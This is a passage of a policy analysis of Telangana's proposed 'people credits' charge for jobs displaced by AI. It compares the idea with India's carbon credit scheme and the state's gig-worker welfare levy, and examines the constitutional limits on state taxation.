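The number of plants with emission targets has shrunk. In January 2026 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change's *Government notifies Greenhouse Gas Emission Intensity Targets for 208 more Carbon-intensive Industries* (2026) put the total at 490. On 7 September BEE withdrew the 2025–26 targets for 21 refineries and 173 textile plants, more than five months after that year had ended. About 295 plants still have a target for that year, the scheme's first. Business Standard's *India drops FY26 emission targets for refiners, textiles amid war woes* (2026) attributes the withdrawal partly to the war in West Asia, which had raised refiners' costs. Steel, the largest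 industrial emitter, has only draft targets, for 255 plants, according to Goyal and Kumar's *India's iron and steel sector moves closer to CCTS compliance*.

The waiver for refineries suggests a problem for people credits. Companies cut the most jobs when business is poor, which is also when they would push hardest for relief. If Telangana gave in as the Union government did, it would stop charging companies when the most people needed compensation.

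Carbon credits also offer exporters a benefit that people credits would not. From January 2027 the United Kingdom will charge for the carbon in certain imports, and importers will be able to claim relief for a carbon price already paid in India, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UK Adds India's Carbon Credit Trading Scheme To Qualifying Carbon Pricing List* (2026). An Indian steelmaker may therefore prefer to pay at home. No country charges Indian software exporters for the people they didn't hire, so people credits would only add to their costs.

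### A tax and a market in one speech

Governments can price carbon with a tax or with tradable credits, which Columbia Business School treats as separate ways to create the same incentive. With a tax, the state sets the price per tonne and companies decide how much to emit, while with tradable credits, the state sets the quantity and supply and demand determine the price. India's scheme uses tradable credits, but it fixes emissions per unit of product rather than total emissions.

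The government keeps some influence over the price. The BEE procedure allows a floor and a ceiling, and Diddi said officials had chosen targets to keep the cost near $10 a tonne.

With either a carbon tax or credits priced at $10 a tonne, a plant gains $10 for each tonne it cuts, but the two methods can produce very different bills. The dirtier of the invented cement works emits 620,000 tonnes a year, so it would pay $6.2 million in tax but $200,000 for 20,000 credits. The cleaner works would pay $5.7 million in tax but could earn $300,000 under the credit scheme.

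The choice matters to a government that needs money, because the tax would raise $11.9 million from the two works and the credits would raise nothing. BEE gives the credits away, and any later payment goes from one company to another. A government can auction permits instead, but India does not. The term "carbon price" is also open to dispute here. Shukla and Shandilya (2026) argued in *Carbon Credits, Not Carbon Prices* that India's scheme may not qualify for relief from the European Union's border charge.

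Reddy conflated credits with taxes when he used carbon credits as his model but spoke of a tax. He wanted money to compensate people, and a tax would raise it, but a copy of India's carbon market would not.

### The carbon scheme with workers in place of carbon

Suppose Telangana copied the carbon scheme anyway. All the numbers here are invented. The state sets a target of 9 workers for every Rs 1 crore of revenue. A company with fewer workers than its target has to buy a credit for each missing worker, at Rs 2 lakh per credit, and a company with more can sell its surplus credits.

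| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Rs 1,000 crore | Rs 1,000 crore |
| Workers needed to meet the target | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Workers employed | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Credits | Must buy 1,000 | Can sell 500 |
| Value at Rs 2 lakh each | Owes Rs 20 crore | Can earn Rs 10 crore |

Firm B has only half the credits that Firm A needs. If no other company had any to sell, Firm A would owe a penalty on the remaining 500. At double the credit price, as in the carbon scheme, the penalty would be Rs 20 crore, bringing Firm A's total bill to Rs 30 crore.

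An advantage of this design is that officials would not have to find out why any particular job disappeared, because they could use the payroll and revenue figures already in a company's books. Setting the target, however, would still involve guesswork.

However, such a scheme would charge the wrong company for Reddy's purposes. Firm A could be a bank, an IT services company or a call centre. If it cut staff with the help of an AI model, the American company that sold it the model would pay nothing. The carbon scheme likewise charges the plant that burns the coal, not the mine that sold it.

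Firm A would pay even if it had never used AI. If its revenue is Rs R crore and it has W workers, it owes Rs 2 lakh × (9R − W). This equals an 18 percent tax on revenue minus a subsidy of Rs 2 lakh per worker. For Firm A, the tax is Rs 180 crore and the subsidy is Rs 160 crore. So anything that raises revenue per worker raises the bill, including better training, a new product or a price increase. Suppose Firm A's clients pay in dollars and the dollar rises 5 percent against the rupee. The firm's revenue rises to Rs 1,050 crore for the same work by the same workers, its target rises to 9,450 workers, and it owes Rs 29 crore instead of Rs 20 crore.

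BEE avoids much of this problem because it measures output such as cement in tonnes, a unit that doesn't change when the rupee falls. Software has no such unit, and revenue is the obvious substitute.

In 2023–24 Telangana's IT sector had about 3.5 workers for each crore of exports. If the state had made that ratio the target for the following year, when exports grew by 16.6 percent, the sector would have needed about 11 lakh workers, but it had 9.39 lakh. Companies would have been short of roughly 1.64 lakh credits, worth about Rs 3,300 crore at the invented price, even though the official headcount fell by only 7,000 that year. Officials could lower the target every year to allow for normal productivity growth, but they would have to decide how much productivity would have grown without AI.

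The formula could miss most of the job cuts at GCCs, the offices that make Hyderabad vulnerable. A GCC usually sells only to its parent company and charges its costs plus a fixed margin. If it dismisses a tenth of its staff, its costs and therefore its revenue fall, and the number of workers per crore of revenue may hardly change. If the parent buys the AI licences abroad, they don't appear in the Indian accounts either.

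The 1,000 workers displaced from Firm A would get nothing directly and would benefit only if the subsidy led some company to hire them. Firm B would earn up to Rs 10 crore for people it already employed. A subsidy of Rs 2 lakh a year would halve the cost of a trainee on Rs 4 lakh but take only a tenth off the cost of an engineer on Rs 20 lakh, so it would mainly encourage low-paid hiring. Firm A might also put 1,000 contract cleaners and guards on its own payroll, which would eliminate its bill without creating any jobs.

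Trading between industries would matter more for people credits than it does for carbon credits. If AI reduced staff across the IT sector, few IT companies would have credits to sell. Hotels and building firms, which Reddy wants to grow, might have plenty. A ban on transfers between industries, like the one in BEE's draft, would stop them from selling credits to IT companies. Under open trading, software companies would end up paying hotels for credits.

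### Charging the company that sells the AI

Reddy's remark about companies worth trillions of dollars suggests he meant AI developers. The Siasat Daily understood him to mean a levy on them for each displaced job. To collect it, officials would have to estimate the number of displaced jobs, which is already difficult, and then divide them among developers.

The bank in the earlier example hired 60 fewer graduates because of AI. At Rs 2 lakh a job, the bill would be Rs 1.2 crore. But the bank may use a coding tool from one company that runs on a model from another, as well as a free model that its own engineers downloaded. Each developer could plausibly say that the others' products displaced the graduates. The developers also couldn't calculate their own bills without the bank's hiring plans. They would probably raise prices for every customer in the state, including a hospital that used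 AI to see more patients and dismissed nobody.

The other reading is an earmarked tax on AI revenue. The state would charge developers a percentage of their sales to customers in Telangana and put the money into a fund reserved by law for displaced workers. If those sales came to Rs 1,000 crore, an invented figure, a 2 percent tax would raise Rs 20 crore, enough to give 1,000 people Rs 2 lakh each.

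Officials would calculate this tax from sales, so they would need to count lost jobs only to decide who could claim from the fund. But sales would also be difficult to measure. A bank in London may buy one licence for all its offices, and someone would have to work out Hyderabad's share. An office software subscription may include an AI assistant at no separate charge, and the seller would have an incentive to value the assistant at close to zero.

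| | Who pays | What officials must measure | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradable people credits | Companies with few workers for their revenue | Workers and revenue | Companies with many workers for their revenue |
| Charge per displaced job | AI developers | Displaced jobs, and each developer's share of them | The state, for displaced workers |
| Earmarked tax on AI revenue | AI developers | AI sales to customers in Telangana | The state, for displaced workers |

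A government can tax carbon at the source because each fuel releases a nearly fixed amount of carbon dioxide per unit of heat. In BEE's table of standard factors, anthracite coal releases 98.3 tonnes per terajoule and natural gas releases 56.1. Taxing coal at the mine therefore gives nearly the same result as measuring emissions at every chimney. AI has no equivalent factor, because the same amount of use might replace a clerk, help a doctor or write a birthday poem. A tax on developers' sales would be only loosely related to lost jobs.

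There are good reasons to charge the companies that use AI instead, since they decide whom to hire, hold the payroll records, and have offices in the state. But Telangana is also trying to attract these companies, and they don't always keep the savings from AI. An IT services company whose clients demand a discount because of AI may cut jobs and end up with no extra profit to tax. AI developers are fewer and easier to identify, and they get paid no matter which of their customers cuts jobs.

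A tax on AI developers' revenue fits Reddy's words best, because it would charge the companies he described and raise money for the purpose he gave, but it has little to do with carbon credits. If the state decided that the link to lost jobs mattered more, it would have to charge the businesses that use AI, such as banks and outsourcing companies. That would be much harder to defend politically than charging a company worth trillions.

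### Whether a lost job is like pollution

The comparison with pollution has moral appeal regardless of the details of the credit scheme. A factory that dumps waste into a river saves money but harms people downstream. Reddy claims that a company that profits from AI similarly harms the people whose jobs disappear.

One difference between people credits and carbon credits is that lost jobs are harder to measure than emissions. Chemists agree that burning a tonne of carbon produces about 3.66 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but there is no equivalent measure for a lost job. Lost jobs also aren't interchangeable the way tonnes of carbon dioxide are. A single price per job would treat a 23-year-old who finds other work in a month the same as a 45-year-old software tester with a mortgage, who suffers much more.

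Replacing workers with AI also causes a different kind of harm from carbon emissions. Carbon dioxide from a cement works harms people who neither made nor bought the cement, and nobody gains from the gas itself. When a company replaces a worker with AI, the worker's loss may come with somebody else's gain. Suppose an accountant uses AI to halve the fees that 100 small shops pay and lets an assistant go. The shopkeepers can spend the savings on stock or staff, and some of that spending creates work. Economists call a loss that reaches people through prices and wages a pecuniary externality. An old bakery suffers the same kind of loss when a new one opens across the road. Economists don't usually regard such losses as a reason for a tax.

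The two policies also have different aims. A carbon price is meant to reduce emissions, and it fails if companies pay and keep emitting as much as before. Reddy wanted compensation for victims and did not ask companies to use less AI. The Siasat Daily quotes him as calling AI "mankind's greatest invention", and he invited AI companies to Hyderabad in the same speech. India's carbon scheme doesn't compensate victims, so a farmer who loses a crop to extreme heat receives nothing when a steel plant buys a credit.

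Still, some of the costs of AI disruption do fall on people outside the transaction. National Herald's *CM Reddy floats ‘people credits’ tax on AI firms for job losses* reports Reddy's argument that companies that gain from AI should carry the social costs. The 60 graduates the bank did not hire had no part in its deal with an AI developer. Their families may have borrowed to pay for their degrees. Taxpayers helped to fund the colleges, and they will pay for retraining and lose the income tax that the graduates would have paid. If thousands of graduates look for work at once, each of them makes the search harder for the others. The bank and the developer don't have to consider any of these costs when they agree on a price.

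The reply is stronger in Hyderabad because its GCCs serve companies abroad. If AI makes a GCC cheaper to run, the gain may go to the parent company's shareholders or to its customers in London and New York, and any new work may appear there too. Graduates in Telangana would then benefit little.

The reply justifies some payment towards the costs of displacement, but it doesn't establish how large the payment should be or why AI should be treated differently from other causes of job loss. Taxpayers bear much the same cost when a company dismisses people because it lost a contract or moved the work to another city. AI would deserve separate treatment mainly if it displaced so many people at once that they could not find other jobs, which has not happened in Hyderabad so far. The argument is also awkward for Hyderabad because multinationals built up many of the city's GCCs by moving work from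 richer countries, and the towns that lost those jobs bore similar costs.

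## Telangana's levy on gig-work platforms

On 30 March 2026, three days after Reddy's speech, the Telangana assembly passed the Platform-Based Gig Workers (Registration, Social Security and Welfare) Act. It makes companies such as Uber and Swiggy pay into a welfare fund for the drivers and couriers who work through their apps. This levy on technology companies is closer to Reddy's idea than carbon credits are. The rules for collecting the money took effect on 14 November.

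The law calls these companies aggregators because their apps connect customers with people who provide a service. Gupta explains in *Beyond the app* that aggregators treat these workers as independent contractors, which has kept them out of the provident fund and state insurance that Indian employees get.

### How the fee works

The Act covers any platform that provides a listed service in Telangana, even if the company operates from another state or abroad. The *Telangana Platform Based Gig Workers (Registration, Social Security and Welfare) Act, 2026* (Telangana Gazette, 2026) lists ride sharing, deliveries, online marketplaces, healthcare and media, among other services, and ends the list with "any other goods and services provider platform".

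Each company had 45 days from the Act's start to register with a new welfare board and hand over its database of workers. The board gives every worker an identity number that is valid on all platforms. Companies must report new workers within 30 days and update their worker counts every quarter.

Each platform pays a fee set as a percentage of what it pays its workers, and deposits it at the end of each month. L. Venkat Ram Reddy (2026) reported in *Telangana Gig Workers Welfare Fund May Mobilise up to Rs 206 Cr* that the rules cap the fee at 2 percent of each eligible payout. The government can set different rates for different services. Platforms must also send details of every payment to a government verification system in real time, so officials can compare the fee with those payments without waiting for an annual audit.

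A company that doesn't pay owes interest and a fine. The fine is Rs 50,000 for the first offence, Rs 1 lakh for the second, Rs 1.5 lakh for the third, and five times the unpaid fee from the fourth onward. The early fines are trivial for a large company. One that owes Rs 1 crore for a month would be fined 0.5% of that amount for a first offence, but Rs 5 crore for a fourth.

Aggregators are supposed to bear the fee themselves, and the rules forbid them to deduct it from workers' pay. The Act's own ban refers only to amounts payable under contracts or terms from before the Act began. A platform could still offer less per delivery in its next contract or raise its prices. The government could limit such pay cuts, because the Act lets it set standard rates of pay.

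The labour minister chairs the board, which has 19 members and a technical expert as a special invitee. Nine are officials, including the heads of the IT and commercial tax departments. The government nominates the other ten: four workers, four representatives of the platforms and two people from civil society. The board may spend up to 5 percent of the fund's annual receipts on its administration.

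### Transactions or payouts

Reports differ on what the percentage applies to. A government press release quoted by The Siasat Daily described a levy of 1 to 2 percent "on transactions". At the launch in November, Congress leader Rahul Gandhi said 1 percent of every transaction, whether a ride or a delivery, would go to the workers' board, according to IANS's *Rahul Gandhi launches Telangana Gig Workers' Welfare scheme* (2026).

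If a customer pays Rs 300 for a meal and its delivery, and the courier gets Rs 40, a 2 percent fee would be Rs 6 on the transaction but only Rs 0.80 on the courier's payout.

Platforms pay the fee on their payouts to workers. The Act defines a payout as "any net payments" that the platform makes to the worker, and its verification system tracks those payments, not customers' bills. *Telangana legislative assembly passed, Telangana Platform Based Gig Workers*, a summary by the law firm KSandK, calls the levy a "transaction-based fee on payouts". That wording probably explains the confusion about what the fee is based on, since the platform calculates it at each transaction but on the worker's share.

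The department's revenue estimate also fits this reading. If a 1 percent levy raises Rs 103 crore a year, it applies to Rs 10,300 crore. Divided among six lakh workers, that is about Rs 14,300 a month each, a plausible average for earnings when some of them work part-time.

Under the Act, the companies file returns annually and the board meets at least once a quarter. The same press report also wrongly states that returns are quarterly and that the board meets once a year. The press release put the cap on the board's costs at 4 percent, not 5.

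Under a fee on payouts, companies offering much the same service could owe different amounts because of their business models. A ride app could let passengers pay drivers directly and charge the drivers a subscription. It would then make no net payment to the drivers, so it may owe nothing under the Act's definition, while a competitor that collects the fare and passes it on owes the full fee. PRS Legislative Research's *State Legislative Brief* raised this problem about a similar fee in Karnataka.

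### What the money could pay for

The state's labour department, now called Shakti, expects the fee to raise Rs 103 crore a year at 1 percent and Rs 206 crore at 2 percent, for nearly six lakh workers and their families. Gandhi gave a figure of 1 percent, so the lower estimate is probably the better guide for the first year.

| | Fee of 1 percent | Fee of 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Total per year | Rs 103 crore | Rs 206 crore |
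| Per worker | about Rs 1,700 | about Rs 3,400 |
| Per worker, if the board spends its full 5 percent | about Rs 1,630 | about Rs 3,260 |
| Per person, if each worker has three dependants | about Rs 410 | about Rs 815 |

The scheme Gandhi launched promises Rs 5 lakh of accident insurance, Rs 10 lakh of health cover, and rest areas with Wi-Fi, according to The New Indian Express's *Rahul Gandhi launches Telangana gig workers’ welfare scheme* (2026). The March press release had also promised pensions and maternity benefits.

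Accident insurance looks affordable. Even a 1 percent levy would raise enough in a year to cover 2,060 claims at the full Rs 5 lakh, or one for every 290 workers. Health cover would be much harder to fund. If the average hospital bill were Rs 50,000, an invented figure, the same revenue would pay for 20,600 stays, or one for every 29 workers. If families are included, that falls to one for every 116 people, and more than one in 116 probably need a hospital in an ordinary year. The state would have to restrict the cover, use an existing public health scheme or add money from its budget. The Act allows the fund to receive government grants, worker contributions and corporate donations.

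The fund is too small to provide an adequate pension. If it saved Rs 3,400 a year for a worker over 30 years, the worker would have about Rs 1 lakh before interest, enough for Rs 1,000 a month for eight and a half years. Saving that much would leave nothing for insurance.

The fund also could not replace wages for many people. A 2 percent fee raises about a week's pay per worker per year. If one worker in 50 lost all their work in a year and the fund paid for nothing else, it could give each of those workers a year's average earnings. If one in ten did, each would get about ten weeks' earnings.

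As a sense of scale for people credits, Rs 206 crore would pay 10,300 people Rs 2 lakh each, the hypothetical sum used earlier. That would cover the official fall in IT jobs in 2024–25, but only about a seventh of the highest estimate of that year's shortfall.

### Nineteen months from draft to rules

The gig-work levy had far more political support than people credits have had. Congress had promised such a law before the 2023 state election, Gandhi had taken up the workers' cause himself, and Rajasthan had already passed a similar Act. Moving from a published draft to working rules still took 19 months.

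The labour department circulated the draft on 15 April 2025. It proposed a fee of 1 to 2 percent of payouts, and up to a year in prison for anyone who failed to pay, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Draft Telangana Gig and Platform Workers (Registration, Social Security, and Welfare) Bill, 2025*. PRS objected that the draft specified no benefits, and that its definition of a gig worker might include a graphic designer on an ordinary contract. The final Act narrowed the definition to people who get work through a platform, but it still leaves the benefits to later schemes.

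In June 2025 the government planned to add the charge to customers' bills, according to Telangana Today's *Telangana to levy 1–2 per cent cess on gig services* (2025). It later returned to a fee on the companies. It also dropped the prison term after talks with app companies and worker groups, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana Set To Drop Jail Term For Gig Aggregators*.

The cabinet approved the Bill in November 2025 and planned to introduce it in the winter session. The government then considered an ordinance, which would have taken effect without a vote, but dropped the idea and waited for the budget session, according to South First's *Telangana government to table gig workers’ welfare Bill* (2026). Aggregators told the labour minister, G. Vivek Venkatswamy, that they were losing money and that a heavy charge would strain them further. He told the assembly that the government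 had persuaded them that the workers needed social security, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana Assembly Passes Bill for Welfare, Social Security of Gig Workers*.

The governor approved the Act on 25 April 2026. Around 1 May, according to Hyderabad Mail, officials promised guidelines within 10 to 15 days, but the guidelines took more than six months. The Government of Telangana's order *G.O.Ms.No. 7* (2026) brought the Act into force on 2 June. Companies had 45 days to register, so their deadline was 17 July, four months before there were rules on how to register.

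The workers' unions pushed the government to move faster by holding a 12-hour strike on 22 July and calling an indefinite one from 8 August. As that date approached, the chief minister told officials to hurry so that enforcement could start on 15 August, according to The Siasat Daily's *Telangana set to roll out gig workers' welfare law from Aug 15* (2026). About four lakh workers were expected to join the second strike. Deccan Chronicle reported that the unions called it off hours before it began, after Venkatswamy met them and the companies and assured them that the guidelines would come soon. The government missed its August date by three months. In September, Kunda's *11 hours shifts, no job security* (2026) reported that most of the gig workers he interviewed in Hyderabad had never heard of the law.

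If Telangana published a draft people-credits law alongside its budget in March 2027 and moved at the same speed as it did on the gig-work levy, it would issue the rules in October 2028. The assembly's five-year term ends around December 2028. Reddy would have to start collecting a new tax from technology companies weeks before an election or leave that to the winner.

### The Union government's own charge on platforms

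India also has a national charge of this kind, at least in law. The Code on Social Security, 2020, which came into force on 21 November 2025, requires aggregators to contribute 1 to 2 percent of their annual turnover to a fund for gig and platform workers. The contribution can't exceed 5 percent of what an aggregator pays those workers.

The Code provides for life and disability insurance, healthcare, maternity benefits and old-age protection, but workers get nothing until the government sets up specific schemes, as Business Standard's *Telangana gig workers' law goes beyond Centre's social security framework* (2026) reports. The Union's draft rules also required a worker to spend 90 days with one aggregator, or 120 days across several. Shaik Salauddin, president of the Telangana Gig and Platform Workers Union, objected to that condition on behalf of a national federation, which argued that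 workers could lose benefits through an accident or a sudden loss of work, according to The Siasat Daily. Telangana registers workers from their first day, but its board can require a minimum number of jobs per quarter before paying benefits, except when a worker dies on the job.

Telangana's law goes further mainly because it regulates the work itself. Platforms must give workers 14 days' notice before changing their terms. They must also give seven days' notice and a written reason before removing a worker, unless the worker threatens a customer's safety. Platforms must explain how workers can find out about the automated systems that affect their fares and earnings. Workers can take complaints to a state officer, and platforms with at least 100 workers need an internal committee for disputes.

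A 2 percent levy on payouts to workers, under the state's formula, could be higher or lower than a 2 percent levy on turnover, under the Union's. A delivery company with a turnover of Rs 100 crore that pays its couriers Rs 60 crore would owe Rs 1.2 crore under the state's formula and Rs 2 crore under the Union's. A ride app that counts only its commission as turnover might have a turnover of Rs 20 crore and pay its drivers Rs 80 crore. It would owe Rs 1.6 crore under the state's formula and Rs 40 lakh under the Union's. Business Standard's *Turnover-linked levy could be fairer for gig workers than payouts* (2026) raises the related concern that a contribution tied to individual transactions could burden companies much more unevenly than one tied to turnover.

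The Telangana Act counts its fee as the contribution companies owe under the Code, to avoid charging them twice. The courts would have to decide whether a state can do that, and companies are already challenging Karnataka's similar Act in court.

### What people credits could borrow

Much of the levy's design would suit a tax on AI companies. Telangana could put the money in a separate fund, cap the fund's running costs, and give seats on its board to the companies and the people the fund is meant to help. It could set a range for the tax rate in law and choose the exact rate later. It could also word the law to cover companies outside the state, as it did for platforms.

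The duty to hand over data may be the most useful part of the levy law. In January 2022, the Union's register of informal workers listed 10,536 gig and platform workers in Telangana. The labour minister put the number at four lakh in March 2026, and his department was using a figure of nearly six lakh by November. The government passed the levy without knowing how many workers it would help, and required the platforms to supply their names. A people-credits law could similarly require large employers in Hyderabad to report their hiring, departures and use of AI. These reports would provide the count Reddy asked for in February, but not the reason for each change.

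The gig-work levy is based on payouts to workers such as couriers, and platforms already record the date, amount and recipient of each payout. A tax on AI companies for lost jobs could not use the same base, because a displaced job leaves no such record.

A fee on payouts also falls when a company replaces its workers, just as they need help. A delivery company that pays its couriers Rs 100 crore a year and owes a fee of Rs 2 crore would owe only Rs 1 crore after replacing half of them with robots. A 2 percent fee on salaries in Hyderabad's offices would have the same problem. At a salary of Rs 4 lakh per graduate, the bank in the earlier example would pay a fee of Rs 8 lakh a year for 100 graduates but only Rs 3.2 lakh for 40, which would give it a reason to hire fewer.

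Telangana also could not extend the levy to AI developers just by adding them to the Act's list of services, although the government can amend that list without a new vote. A company that sells access to a model pays no gig worker when it makes a sale, so a 2 percent levy on payouts would raise nothing. The closest equivalent to a payout is the customer's invoice. To copy the gig-work levy, Telangana would therefore charge a percentage of each AI invoice in the state and have the seller report it to a system like the one for payouts. This would amount to the earmarked tax on AI revenue, and officials would still have to decide who should receive the money.

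Deciding who should benefit from the levy is fairly easy for gig work, because the companies already pay the workers it is meant to help. Those workers are also organised, and could threaten to stop Hyderabad's food deliveries when the government was slow to issue rules after the law passed. Graduates who were never hired have no shared employer or union, and no equivalent way to press for rules.

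## Whether an Indian state can impose such a tax

In late June 2026, five app companies and an industry body, the Internet and Mobile Association of India, asked the High Court in neighbouring Karnataka to strike down that state's gig workers Act. The companies were Swiggy, Zepto, Urban Company, Valmo Transportation and Eternal, which owns the food delivery app Zomato. Karnataka's Act closely resembles Telangana's, so the case is the nearest thing to a test of whether a state can make technology companies pay for workers' welfare. A tax on AI companies would face a further hurdle, because the Constitution lets Indian states impose only certain taxes.

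Karnataka, like Telangana, charges platforms a percentage of what they pay their workers. *The Karnataka Platform Based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Act, 2025* allows a fee of 1 to 5 percent of each payout. In February 2026 the state set the fee at 1 percent for all platforms, with a cap per transaction that varies by service, according to Deccan Herald. Reports from the court give the fee as 50 paise (half a rupee) for a two-wheeler trip, 75 paise for a three-wheeler and Re 1 for a four-wheeler. These are probably the caps. If so, a platform that pays a courier Rs 40 for a delivery owes 40 paise, and one that pays a taxi driver Rs 400 owes Re 1 instead of Rs 4.

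Swiggy, Zepto and other companies want the Karnataka High Court to quash the Gig Workers Welfare Act, its rules, the welfare board and the order that set the fee. They are also contesting notices from May requiring them to set up committees for disputes with workers, as Siddesh M S reported in *Swiggy, Zepto, others move Karnataka High Court challenging Gig Workers Welfare Act* (2026).

### The case against Karnataka's Act

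The companies rely mainly on Article 254 of the Constitution. Under it, if a state law conflicts with a Union law on a subject on which both Parliament and the states can make laws, the state law is void "to the extent of the repugnancy". The companies argue that the Union's Code on Social Security already covers the subject, since it also requires platforms to contribute to a fund for gig workers. They say Karnataka has created a second system with extra costs, which the Union law does not permit.

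Karnataka's advocate general, K. Shashi Kiran Shetty, replied that the two laws can coexist because the state law applies specifically to gig workers in Karnataka. He also said that platforms were consulted on the law, including on the contribution for each ride, according to IBC World News' *High Court grants interim relief to platforms challenging Karnataka gig workers’ welfare law* (2026). Consultation may make the fee fairer, but it can't give a state a power it lacks. Shaik Salauddin, the Telangana union leader, argued outside court that the Act does not replace the Code and that states may fill the gaps in workers' protection, according to The Siasat Daily's *IFAT, TGPWU oppose challenge to Karnataka Gig Workers Act* (2026).

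The Union government sided with the companies. Its lawyer, Arvind Kamath, called the Act "parallel legislation" in a field the Code already occupies, according to The News Minute's *Karnataka HC stays coercive action against Swiggy, Zomato, Zepto over Gig Workers Act*.

The Supreme Court has used more than one test for this kind of conflict. In *M. Karunanidhi v. Union of India* (1979), it looked for a direct inconsistency that makes it impossible for both laws to operate. Karnataka has a fairly strong case under that test, since a platform can pay two contributions and follow two sets of rules, even if doing so is inconvenient. But in *Deep Chand v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (1959), the Court accepted that a state law can also fail if Parliament meant its own law to be complete. The companies have a stronger case under that test.

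Karnataka's Act predates the Code's entry into force in November 2025, but that does little to help the state. In *State of Kerala v. Mar Appraem Kuri Company* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a conflict arises when Parliament makes a law, even if the law has not yet taken effect, and Parliament passed the Code in 2020.

The weakest point of Karnataka's Act may be a clause meant to prevent double payment. The clause treats the state fee as a platform's whole contribution under the Code, with any difference reconciled each year. The delivery company in the earlier example turns over Rs 100 crore and pays its couriers Rs 60 crore. At 1 percent, it would owe Rs 1 crore under the Code and, ignoring the caps, Rs 60 lakh under the Act. If it pays Karnataka the Rs 60 lakh, the Union could still demand the full Rs 1 crore, because a state can't ordinarily cancel a debt that Parliament created.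 No court has ruled on the clause, so its weakness is an inference. Telangana's Act has a similar clause.

In a separate petition, Uber makes the related argument that Karnataka's rules go beyond the Act, which treats the state fee as a substitute for the Union contribution (Siddesh M S, *Uber moves Karnataka High Court challenging Gig Workers Act*, 2026).

The court could strike down part of the Act and keep the rest, since Article 254 voids only the parts of a state law that conflict with central law. The fee, which is the part that matters for people credits, is less likely to survive than the rules on notice before dismissal and on automated decisions, because the Code mainly covers social security.

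### The orders so far

As of early December 2026, no known order from the court had decided whether the Act is valid. On 1 July, Justice Suraj Govindaraj recused himself from the first petitions because they came through the law firm IndusLaw, hinting at a possible conflict of interest, according to Siddesh M S's *Karnataka High Court Justice Suraj Govindaraj recuses from case on Gig Workers*.

Two days later Justice M. Nagaprasanna refused to suspend the Act but barred the state from taking coercive action against the companies until the next hearing. In return, they had to deposit the fee for the second quarter of 2026 with the court within three weeks. The companies offered a bank guarantee instead and said a deposit would hurt their financial statements. The judge rejected both and said the state was not demanding the money "as a charity", according to Siddesh M S's *Gig Workers Act*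 (2026).

The judge also called the amounts "very meagre" compared with the platforms' service charges, The News Minute reported. But the court asked how Karnataka would spend the money, and compared the fund with earlier labour funds that courts had found underused or misused. The advocate general promised the state would not use the fee until the case ended.

On 28 July Justice Govindaraj heard Uber's petition and gave the company the same protection, with three weeks to make its own deposit. He asked the Union, the state and the welfare board to respond by 24 August and joined the case to the others. IBC World News reported that the first petitions were due back in court on 31 July, while The News Minute gave the date as 14 August. No account of a hearing on either date, or of a later order, was found.

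Karnataka's law therefore remains in force, but the state can't spend these companies' fees. The interim order is mildly encouraging for Telangana, since a judge who thought the Act plainly invalid would probably have suspended it. But judges often leave a law in force while they hear a challenge, so the order is weak evidence of how the case will end.

The final ruling would not bind the High Court in Telangana, but a Supreme Court ruling on appeal would. In July the companies could argue that Telangana and other states had not yet implemented their laws. Telangana's rules took effect in November, so platforms there can now contest an actual charge.

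### What a state may tax

The Constitution's Seventh Schedule divides subjects among three lists. Parliament alone makes laws on the Union List, which includes defence and banking. The states make laws on the State List, which includes police and public health. Both can make laws on the Concurrent List, which includes labour.

In *M.P.V. Sundararamier v. State of Andhra Pradesh* (1958), the Supreme Court held that a power to regulate a subject does not include a power to tax it. The Concurrent List contains no general power to tax. A new state tax must fall under one of the taxes named in the State List, such as those on land, vehicles and electricity, or under Article 246A, which since 2016 has allowed both Parliament and the states to impose goods and services tax (GST).

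Entry 97, the last in the Union List, gives Parliament power over "any tax not mentioned in either of those Lists", meaning the State and Concurrent Lists. None of the three lists mentions a tax on lost jobs or on the use of AI. If Telangana charged companies for each job displaced, as The Siasat Daily described the proposal, a court would probably hold that only Parliament could impose the tax. No Indian court has considered such a tax, but the rule about unlisted taxes is settled.

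### Profits

The states can't tax the profits of AI companies. The Union List includes "corporation tax" and "taxes on income other than agricultural income", so the only income the states can tax is agricultural. Renaming the tax would not help, because Indian courts classify a tax by what it falls on, whatever the legislature calls it.

The Union could add a surcharge to the tax on AI companies' profits, but Telangana would have no automatic claim to the money, because the Constitution excludes surcharges and earmarked cesses from the pool of taxes that the Union shares with the states. Reddy would need a separate agreement on how to distribute the proceeds.

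### AI services

A tax on AI developers' revenue fits Reddy's words best, and Article 246A seems at first to allow it. The Constitution defines GST as any tax on the supply of goods or services, except alcoholic drinks. A 2 percent charge on each AI invoice would almost certainly count as GST, whatever Telangana called it.

But the states can impose GST only on sales within their own borders. Only Parliament can impose it on sales between states, and Article 286 forbids a state to tax services supplied outside it or "in the course of the import" of services into India. If a Hyderabad company buys access to a model from a seller in California, the sale is an import, and if it buys from the developer's subsidiary in Bengaluru, the sale is between states. Telangana could tax only a sale by a supplier in Telangana to a customer in Telangana, and the supplier could avoid the tax by invoicing from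 outside the state.

So Telangana can't impose the tax closest to Reddy's proposal on most of the companies he seems to have had in mind. The Constitution is explicit enough that this conclusion needs little interpretation.

Even on local sales, a special GST rate for AI would be difficult to set. The GST Council recommends rates by a three-quarters majority of weighted votes, and the Union holds a third of those votes, enough for a veto. In *Union of India v. Mohit Minerals* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Council's recommendations don't bind Parliament or state legislatures. Telangana might therefore be able to change its own GST law without the Council's approval. No state has tested how far that freedom goes, and a state that broke with the common rates would annoy companies that sell across India.

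The best precedent for a state surcharge is the one Kerala imposed after the floods of 2018. With the GST Council's approval, Kerala charged an extra 1 percent on many local sales to final consumers for two years. The Constitution allows the Council to recommend special rates after a "natural calamity or disaster", and Telangana would struggle to argue that a fall in graduate hiring qualifies.

Business customers also usually recover the GST they pay. If a GCC buys AI services for Rs 1 crore, GST at the usual 18 percent comes to Rs 18 lakh, but the GCC can generally claim that back because it exports its own services. An ordinary IT company deducts the GST it pays from the GST it collects. Unless Telangana blocked these credits, a higher rate would fall mostly on households, hospitals and other buyers that can't claim them.

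### Professions and employment

Entry 60 of the State List lets states levy "taxes on professions, trades, callings and employments". Selling AI is a trade, so Telangana could tax developers that carry on business in the state. It could also tax the banks and IT companies that use AI.

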